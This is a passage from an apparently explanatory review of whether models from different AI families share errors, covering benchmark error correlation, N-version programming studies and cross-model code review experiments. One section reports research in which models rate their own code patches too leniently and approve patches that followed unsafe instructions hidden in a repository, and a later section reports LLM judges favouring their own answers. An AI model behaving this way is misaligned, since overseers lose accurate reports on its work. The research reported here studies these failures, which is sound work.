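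In practice, choosing a model for each question gained almost nothing. Chen tested four routers on the easier mix, each of which chose a model from the text of the question. The best router scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Two others did worse than the best model alone. The fourth, GPT-5-mini with a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model. The text of a question apparently gives little indication of which model will be right when they disagree. A reviewer has more information because it also sees the answer.

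Chen then went up to 67 models from 21 families.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard, its hardest level | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science, free answer | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
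| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (at most 3%) |

On MATH-500, a Gaussian copula fitted to pairs of models predicted that all 67 models would fail the same 2.1% of questions. The observed rate was about 2.5 times that, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable correlation coefficient and put the factor at 32. The copula is accurate for two models, so the gap is a reason for caution with large panels but has little bearing on an author paired with a single reviewer.

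The science rows use the same set of questions, GPQA-Diamond, with and without the answer options. If 18 models guessed at random on a four-option question, they would all be wrong only about 0.6% of the time, so lucky guesses hide gaps in knowledge that the models share. Removing the options prevents this, but someone then has to decide which answers are right. Chen used a panel of five language models. All the models failed on 3 of the 79 questions when one judge's approval was enough, and on 19 when all five judges had to approve.

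The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its main figures are based on only 17, 13, 10 and 5 questions. Chen also left out the "thinking" versions of models, which reason at length before answering. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6% on MATH-500, and a model that reasons for longer might solve some of the 17 questions that none of them solved.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of these failures may come from errors in the benchmark's answer key. If the key to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and their matching answers look like a shared error.

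Wrong answer keys can even make more accurate models appear to share more errors. Suppose 5% of the keys on a four-option benchmark are wrong, while the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that are each actually right 60% of the time would then give the same answer on 37% of the questions they both appear to miss, close to the 33% expected from random picking. Two models that are each actually right 95% of the time would give the same answer on 91%, because on most of those questions both would have given the correct answer and been marked wrong.

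Kim and colleagues do not report checking the answer keys, though they mention that some wrong options may be closer to correct and so attract better models. Goel and colleagues do not describe a check in their main text. Tieman and Markou's correction removes part of the problem, because the other 36 models would also converge on one answer where the key is wrong.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by randomly flipping between 1% and 10% of the reference labels, and the average ρ only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. But the judges they tested were open-weight models with an accuracy of about 63%, and label errors distort the figures least for weak judges.

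If 20 of the 400 labels were wrong, three strong judges that truly erred on 3% of items, independently of one another, would appear to be 92% accurate with a ρ of 0.59. That is almost exactly the result for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The same assumption gives a ρ of about 0.13 between a strong judge and a weak one, not far from the measured 0.07. This does not show that the labels are wrong. Someone would have to read the items on which all three judges disagree with the label to find out.

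Chen kept only the 63 of 140 programming problems whose published solution passed the grader. The mathematics results are less reliable. Chen re-marked the saved answers after finding that the first grader misread those from wordy models, but doesn't report checking the answer keys for the 17 questions that all the models missed. If ten of the 17 had wrong keys, or correct answers that the grader failed to recognise, β would fall to 2.1%, the rate that the copula predicted.

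### Why one study found little overlap

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, reported a far more encouraging result for errors that a model repeats when asked again. They asked models trivia and science questions with free-text answers. When an answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers from the same model, and if all 16 meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. In the Qwen and Llama families, other errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent ones did not. Rerunning the model can't expose these errors, and a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers did about as well as guessing. But Llama3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

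The 9.6% figure is a strict measure of overlap because it counts only cases where Llama gave 16 wrong answers that all matched each other and Qwen's. In the other 90.4%, Llama may have been right, wrong in a different way, or wrong only some of the time. The figure covers one pair of models from 2024, and Llama was five times the size of Qwen. It also lacks a baseline. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 3% of all questions, 9.6% would still be more than three times the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent.

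The same pair of models can look very similar or barely similar, depending on the measure. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Both fail on 40 questions, and on 24 of those they give the same wrong answer. A makes 50 of its errors consistently, and B makes 5 of those 50 just as consistently.

| Measure | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both err (Kim and colleagues) | 24 of 40, or 60% |
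| A's errors on questions that B also fails | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Pairwise error correlation ρ (Chen, Hossain and colleagues) | 0.33 |
| A's self-consistent errors that B makes consistently too (Tan and colleagues) | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| Co-failure rate β for the two | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |

The 40% is the most relevant figure for someone who wants B to check A's work. It is much less reassuring than 4% or 10%, but B is still right on most of the questions that A gets wrong.

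How far models share errors also depends on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviation scores of a Claude and a Gemini model correlate at only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while the correlations among another group of models average 0.90. With so few tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.36.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 over 568 questions, and the average across all three pairings of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o is 0.77. Forecasting errors depend partly on luck. If two forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have made the same error, even though both may have reasoned well.

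Multiple-choice benchmarks can also distort how similar models appear, because two models that both choose "C" when unsure will share wrong answers even if they don't share a gap in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, after overall skill, was a preference for certain letters, though this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

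Tan and colleagues also tested whether a second model could help detect self-consistent errors. They gave the second model the first model's answer and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it processed the text. The score in the table is the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. All rows are for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions.

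| Models whose internal activity the detector used | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 0.825 |
| With Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| With Llama3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| With Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| With Llama3.1-70B | 0.879 |

Switching to a checker from another family added about 0.01 at either size, and switching to the larger model added about 0.03. A larger model from the same family as the model being checked was therefore a better checker than a small one from another family. Customers of closed models can't use this method because they have no access to the models' internal activity.

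### From answering questions to finding defects

Most of these studies compare how two models answer the same short questions. That gives an idea of θA and θB, but a reviewer's value depends on m, its chance of missing a mistake in the work it checks. A model that would never make a certain mistake in a short exercise may still miss it when reviewing a 2,000-line change.

A benchmark question specifies what the model has to decide, whereas a reviewer has to work that out for itself, and the defect may be something absent, such as a missing test or a case the author never considered. Even the judges in Hossain and colleagues' experiment knew that one of the two responses was supposed to be better. A reviewer gets a single piece of work, which may be sound, and can do harm by objecting to it, but multiple-choice scores don't measure such false alarms.

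Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both leave open-ended work to later research, and models' errors could overlap more or less there than on benchmarks. Over a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction or fail to update one file out of twelve. If such slips are roughly random, another model has a good chance of catching them. But long tasks also come with vague instructions, and two models may fill in the gaps with the same mistaken assumption. Benchmark authors try to remove ambiguous questions, so benchmark figures include little of this kind of shared error.

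## Whether separately written programs fail separately

Whole programs are closer than multiple-choice answers to the code that people send out for review. Engineers have compared separately written programs since the 1970s, a practice called N-version programming. Teams work from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on every input, and a small extra program called a voter passes on the majority's output.

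A system with only two versions has no majority to follow when they disagree, but it can stop safely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a million, so voting cuts failures by a factor of more than 300. Some advocates also expected to save money by testing each version less, since voting would mask its faults. If the failures were not independent, voting would give these less-tested systems less protection than their designers believed.

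### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a simplified anti-missile program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program checks up to 100 radar points against fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to the students because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

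They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed on a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the highest was just under 1%.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and calculated how often two or more versions would fail together by chance:

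P(none fail) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

Over a million cases, this comes to about 126 joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations higher than expected. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. The calculation treats every case as equally hard, so the uneven difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory is enough to explain the excess without any contact between the students.

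Versions written at the two universities failed on some of the same cases. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. The table shows how well four of the Irvine versions would have checked it.

| Irvine version | Its own failures in a million cases | Version 8's 323 failures on which it failed too |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 |
| Version 25 | 97 | 94 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 |
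| Version 24 | 260 | 0 |

Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27, but it was right on 287 of the cases where version 8 was wrong. Version 20, which was ten times as reliable as version 22, was right on none of them.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. Other programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. This is true if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but they handled only one of these possibilities. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 cases where the second did.

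Programs with different mistakes can also fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some of the correlated failures to apparently unrelated logical errors. Certain unusual inputs caused trouble in several parts of the solution, so two programs could fail on the same input in different places. Finding no shared bug in two programs is therefore weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs.

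### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students Michael Lyu, Mark Joseph and John Kelly. They argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested the method properly because the programs were a class project with no required development standards and too little testing, which Avizienis called a "casual programming process". They also thought the problem described in the six-page specification was too small to allow much diversity. In a later UCLA experiment with stricter rules, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

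Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* nearly five years after their first paper. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had published no test of whether programs failed on the same inputs, which is what a vote depends on. The longer UCLA specification, 64 pages, prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers less room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA group that included Kelly had tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

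Joseph also objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has failed too. That is true for an aircraft in flight, but in the Swedish railway system a disagreement stopped the trains, which was the safe result.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, because their critics had no failure data showing that separately written programs fail independently. But Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. In their reply, they report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions with a vote, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the failure rate with a vote would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

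It remained unclear whether a stricter process would make programs fail more independently. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) covers a later flight-control experiment that used a revised version of the UCLA rules. After the first acceptance test, a vote among three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version, compared with four times less often in the NASA experiment. Bishop credits the improvement largely to better programs with fewer shared faults. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cai and colleagues in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced joint failures.

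Bishop also suspected that the missile problem was close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with OR, so the result is "true" if any condition is true. An error in one condition therefore affects the result only when all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false on 10% of inputs, and two programs each get the remaining condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of each other. Each program visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both visibly fail on 10% × 1% × 1%, or 0.001%, which is ten times the product of their visible failure rates. The programs fail together more often than that product predicts because their errors, though unrelated, can show only on the same 10% of inputs.

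American aviation rules effectively allowed the most critical systems no more than one critical failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

### Coding agents and the missile problem

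In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They asked 23 models, run through five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), to write one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases.

The 48 programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had errors in the same two conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains all three, so these programs sometimes reported that the points did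 not fit when they did.

Using different agents to write the two programs helped only a little when both programs were faulty. Both failed on exactly the same cases in 34 of 52 such pairs from the same agent (65%) and 87 of 158 from different agents (55%). But in the other 749 pairs from different agents, at least one program never failed.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The gain from diversity is smaller than it looks, because one very poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the 387, and almost any two partners would outvote it. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases. The eleven Codex programs that passed the screening had no failures, so using any one of them would have beaten the average vote.

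Ron and colleagues also re-examined Knight and Leveson's claim that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification. They found that the specification leaves open how to compute certain angles, and that the two reasonable readings give different answers in borderline cases under the limited-precision comparison. This ambiguity does not explain the circle mistake, which is an error in geometry.

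### Twelve models on 224 problems

One specification can't show how common this is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles, with five programs for each combination. The models include GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the largest ones. The researchers left out problems that nearly all the models solved or nearly all failed, and discarded programs that did not pass three basic tests.

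The study measured structural diversity, meaning how differently the programs are written, with CodeBLEU. This score rates how similar two programs are in wording, grammatical structure and data flow, with most of the weight on the last two. In C++, pairs of programs from the same model averaged 0.76 and pairs from different models averaged 0.55, so different models wrote less similar code. Changing the prompt had little effect on structural diversity.

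Behavioural diversity is about whether the programs fail on the same tests. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, chance alone would give them this many failures in common:

expected shared failures = Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

The researchers calculate a score, Z, by subtracting the number of shared failures expected by chance from the actual number and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests, the number expected by chance is 0.8. If they share 3 failures, Z is 3.0.

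On ordinary tests, Z averaged 2.04, and about two thirds of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. Z equals the pairwise error correlation ρ times √(T − 1), so with ten tests per problem, a Z of 2.04 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68. That is higher than most of the benchmark figures, but it covers only pairs in which both programs failed at least one test.

On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, Z rose to 3.39, which the researchers take as a sign that failures coincide more on harder inputs. However, each problem had about twice as many edge tests as ordinary ones. With ρ unchanged at 0.68, the extra tests alone would raise Z to about 3.0, so they may explain most of the increase.

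The stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas on benchmarks the more accurate models shared more of their errors. The strong models may have avoided the elementary mistakes that the weak ones shared. On one problem, 254 programs timed out because they used a slow method. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

### How much of the gain survives

The researchers then simulated majority votes and compared the improvement with what they would expect if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the expected improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote every program in a group, these figures fell to 27% and 24%.

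If three programs each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, a majority vote fails when two or three of them fail, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. The expected gain over a single program is therefore 7.2 percentage points. If only 0.43 of that gain materialises, the improvement is 3.1 points and the vote fails 6.9% of the time.

| Failure rate after a vote, starting from 10% | Three programs | Five programs |
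|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| With the share of the gain found across all groups | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| With the share found when one model wrote every version | 8.1% | 7.8% |

In the table, each program's job is a single test, but the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for a problem. Three programs that each fail 3 tests out of 30 would therefore all score zero. If those failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test 97.2% of the time and all 30 about 43% of the time, an expected gain of about 43 points. The shares of 0.43 and 0.44 are for gains measured this way and might differ for single tests.

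GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was more reliable alone than any pairing tested. Its reliability was 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the gain expected under independence, at 0.59 for three programs.

To find out why programs failed, the researchers read about 650 partly correct ones from fifteen problems. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 faulty programs for that problem made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining where the values were. Yet the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Counting failure patterns can therefore overstate the diversity of the thinking behind the programs.

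The researchers argue that separately written programs are most likely to fail independently on contest problems, because these are short and have one clearly correct behaviour. But longer tasks also lead to more random mistakes, which different models are less likely to share.

### From writing programs to reading them

Almeida and colleagues studied a set-up closer to an author working with a reviewer. They paired programs and counted a failure only when both were wrong, which assumes that the correct output can always be identified when the two disagree. They used three older contest problems, programs from 14 models, and human-written programs from before language models were common. Pairing improved reliability, especially when the two programs came from different sources, but the gain depended on the problem, the programming language and the models' settings.

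A reviewer reads the program instead of writing it, so counting how often two models write the same bug cannot show whether a model would overlook a bug it would have written itself when it reviews another model's code.

In an older study of eight program versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because test designers may overlook the same cases as programmers. A reviewing model could have the same difficulty if it has to identify the missing case itself.

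Comparing the outputs of two programs also requires less insight than reviewing one program. A difference in outputs shows that at least one program is wrong, even if nobody suspected a problem. A reviewer has to find the fault by reading, and a fault it misses stays in the program for every later input. When outputs can be compared automatically, a team could therefore have the second provider's model write its own version of the code and investigate the inputs on which the two versions disagree. This would miss mistakes like the wrong circle if both models made them, because the two programs would most likely give the same wrong answer.

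## What a second model finds in controlled review experiments

A review experiment gives a model finished work and counts the defects it reports. This measures the reviewer's miss rate directly instead of inferring it from how the model answers questions or writes programs. Choosing what to compare is hard because switching providers changes the model and the conversation, and usually also the information the reviewer gets and the reviewer's ability. Any of these changes could explain a better result.

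| Possible explanation | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The author model reviews the same work in the original conversation and in a new session |
| Information | One reviewer, always in a new session, works with and without the original request |
| Capability | A stronger and a weaker model from the same outside family review the same work |
| Model | The author model and an equally able model from another family review the same work in new sessions |

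No two models are equally good at every kind of review, so experimenters can only approximate the last comparison. A crossed design partly solves this problem by having two models each write a set of work and then review both sets. If one model is the better reviewer, it does better on both sets. If changing the model helps in itself, the two pairings in which a model reviews the other's work do better, taken together, than the two in which a model reviews its own.

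### One hundred and fifty planted errors

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce thirty pieces of work in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, Claude then planted five errors in each piece, one from each of five types, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions.

Claude was the reviewer in four of the ten kinds of review that followed. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work, either with or without the original request. Each kind of review covered every piece three times, for a total of 900 sessions. Song later excluded 14 failed calls and one run of 30 sessions whose records looked unreliable.

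The main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. The table gives averages over sessions, so its F1 values differ slightly from those calculated from the other two columns.

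| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | work and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, original conversation | everything | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
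| Gemini 2.5 Pro | work and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | work and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, sub-agent | work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in original conversation | everything | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 came first, but its lead over Claude in a new session was not statistically significant. The two may still differ, since thirty pieces of work were too few to tell them apart. Only a second review in the original conversation differed significantly from Claude's new-session review, and it was worse.

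Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest precision but found only a fifth to a quarter of the errors, so a weak outside reviewer offered no advantage over the author model. Withholding the request barely changed GPT-5.4's score and raised the Gemini models' scores by 2 to 3 points, though Song did not test those differences for significance.

The two best comparisons for a buyer used Claude and GPT-5.4 in new sessions where each model saw only the work under review. Their first-run results on the 150 errors were as follows.

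| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the two had missed errors independently, both would have missed 94 × 86 / 150, or about 54. They both missed 65. The pairwise correlation is

ρ = (35 × 65 − 21 × 29) / √(56 × 94 × 64 × 86) = 0.31

which is lower than most of the benchmark correlations, although with 150 errors the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.45. The Jaccard overlap, the errors found by both divided by those found by either, is 35 out of 85, or 41%. Independent reviewers with the same recall would have had an overlap of about 25%. GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that Claude missed, but only 38% of those that Claude found. Even so, it caught 29 errors that Claude had passed.

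A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference is statistically significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material. On the pieces where no model call failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review to the mixed pair caught only two more errors.

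The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. On code, Claude's fresh-session review had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, Claude scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% with the request and 40.7% without it, and all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. Claude led on code because it raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%). But each category has only ten pieces of work, and Song gives no uncertainty intervals for these scores.

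Some false alarms came from using a different model. A keyword search attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training, though nobody checked these classifications by hand. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool from the author's model family did not exist. Outside reviewers also labelled 55% of their false alarms "major" or "critical", compared with 28% for Claude, so severity labels are a poor guide to which findings to check first. A correct report of a bug that Claude had introduced by accident would also count as a false alarm.

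There are serious reasons for caution about all these figures. The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed. The Claude reviews survive only as transcriptions, without the raw output, and in the excluded run 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. A program matched findings to errors, and nobody audited it. It counts a finding on the right line as a match even if the finding describes a different problem. It may also undercount Claude's findings, because many were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

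The planted errors also limit what the experiment can show about shared blind spots. Claude deliberately put them in its own text, so they are not a sample of the mistakes it makes without noticing. Each model might do better or worse at finding the errors that a real author leaves behind.

### What a new session changes

The easiest of the four comparisons to make is to change the conversation while keeping the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code patches and other actions. The same action appeared sometimes in the model's own earlier turn and sometimes in a new conversation, where a user presented it.

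Models rated their own patches too generously when the conversation showed that they had just written them. In new conversations, they rated a random patch that passed its tests above a random one that failed 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. In another test, the researchers hid unsafe instructions in a code repository and kept the patches that followed them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch in the conversation where they had written it.

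Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias was much weaker, or absent, for work by another model or a person. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related pattern, in which models leave errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's text. It reports that adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error often prompts the correction, so the model is able to correct the error but does not do so unprompted.

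A new session with the model that wrote the output is enough to avoid this bias, but how much that helps in practice is less clear. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) first reported that review in a fresh session beat review in the original conversation. In the corrected version, the difference is 1.5 points of F1 and no longer significant, though a fresh session still clearly beats a second review in the same conversation. The difference may be small because the errors were planted. If models are lenient mainly towards text they have just written, a test that uses errors inserted in another session will not show much of the effect.

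### Claude and GPT review each other's programs

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the crossed design with errors that the models made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 recent contest problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the program but could not run anything. It had to return either the original program or a complete corrected version, which was then checked with hidden tests.

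| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

Review by a model from another provider added 21 correct programs (first row), but GPT-5.5 gained 15 by reviewing its own work (second row), so the change of provider doesn't explain most of the gain. Across both authoring models, the mixed pairings ended with 200 correct programs out of 232, and the same-model pairings with 204. The mixed pairings fixed five more errors (29 against 24) but broke twice as many correct programs (18 against 9).

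Capability explains most of this pattern, since Claude was both the better author and the better reviewer of both sets. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's ten wrong programs, no more than Claude did, but ten programs are too few to show whether the two models catch different errors. In the best pairing, Claude may have partly solved the problems afresh instead of just reviewing GPT-5.5's programs. When Claude wrote the programs alone, it got 106 right at about half the cost of having it review GPT-5.5's.

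The results cover one pair of models on short, self-contained problems. One of the "fixes" only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading the answer. Xiang and colleagues think their instructions may have encouraged needless rewriting, because the reviewer never had to decide separately whether the program needed changing.

A small trial on a real codebase points in the other direction. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had Codex review ten answers by Claude and Claude review ten by Codex. Codex raised an important problem in six of Claude's answers, and Claude did so in two of Codex's. But the two sets of tasks differed, and a Claude model judged which problems were important. Neither model reviewed its own answers, so the trial cannot show that a second provider was needed to find these problems.

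Xu and Chen also found that an early version of their review software recorded a review as complete even if only 1% of the text had reached the reviewer. Another bug let the software accept a verdict from a reviewer program that had crashed. In any such experiment, counting failed reviews as clean makes a reviewer appear to miss more defects and raise fewer false alarms than it does. In Song's data, scoring the failed calls as reviews without findings lowers GPT-5.4's F1 from 32.3% to 30.9%.

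### Checking solutions that resemble one's own

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared many more pairings. They had 37 open models solve mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, then judge solutions as correct or incorrect. The solutions came from the judging model itself, other models in its family, or models in other families.

Their measure, verifier gain, assumes that the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer:

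gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right. A verifier that accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points over the solver alone. If it accepted 80% of the wrong answers instead, it would accept 32 of them, and the gain would fall to 3 points.

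On average, gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the questions accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were in wording and meaning. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, even when the two models came from different families.

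The newest models tested may gain little from self-checking because they already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 models included phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gain from self-checking in both Qwen generations but increased the gain from checking solutions from other model families.

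This is the best evidence here for changing families, but the averages compare different solvers. A strong model checking itself has little room for improvement, because a solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. When the same model checks other families, its average includes weak solvers with much more room to improve. A strong solver's errors may also be harder to spot than a weak solver's. The resemblance result suggests that these differences don't fully explain the benefit of changing families, but the study does not report the size of that benefit for two equally strong models. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

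Gains were also larger for logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but a verifier that lacks the relevant information has no similarly quick way to check a factual answer. For factual claims, a second model mainly helps if it has information that the author model lacks.

### Favouritism or a shared mistake

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model used as a judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

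Other researchers doubt that such results show a preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges scored their own selections above those of other models. The difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that could barely distinguish good selections from bad ones.

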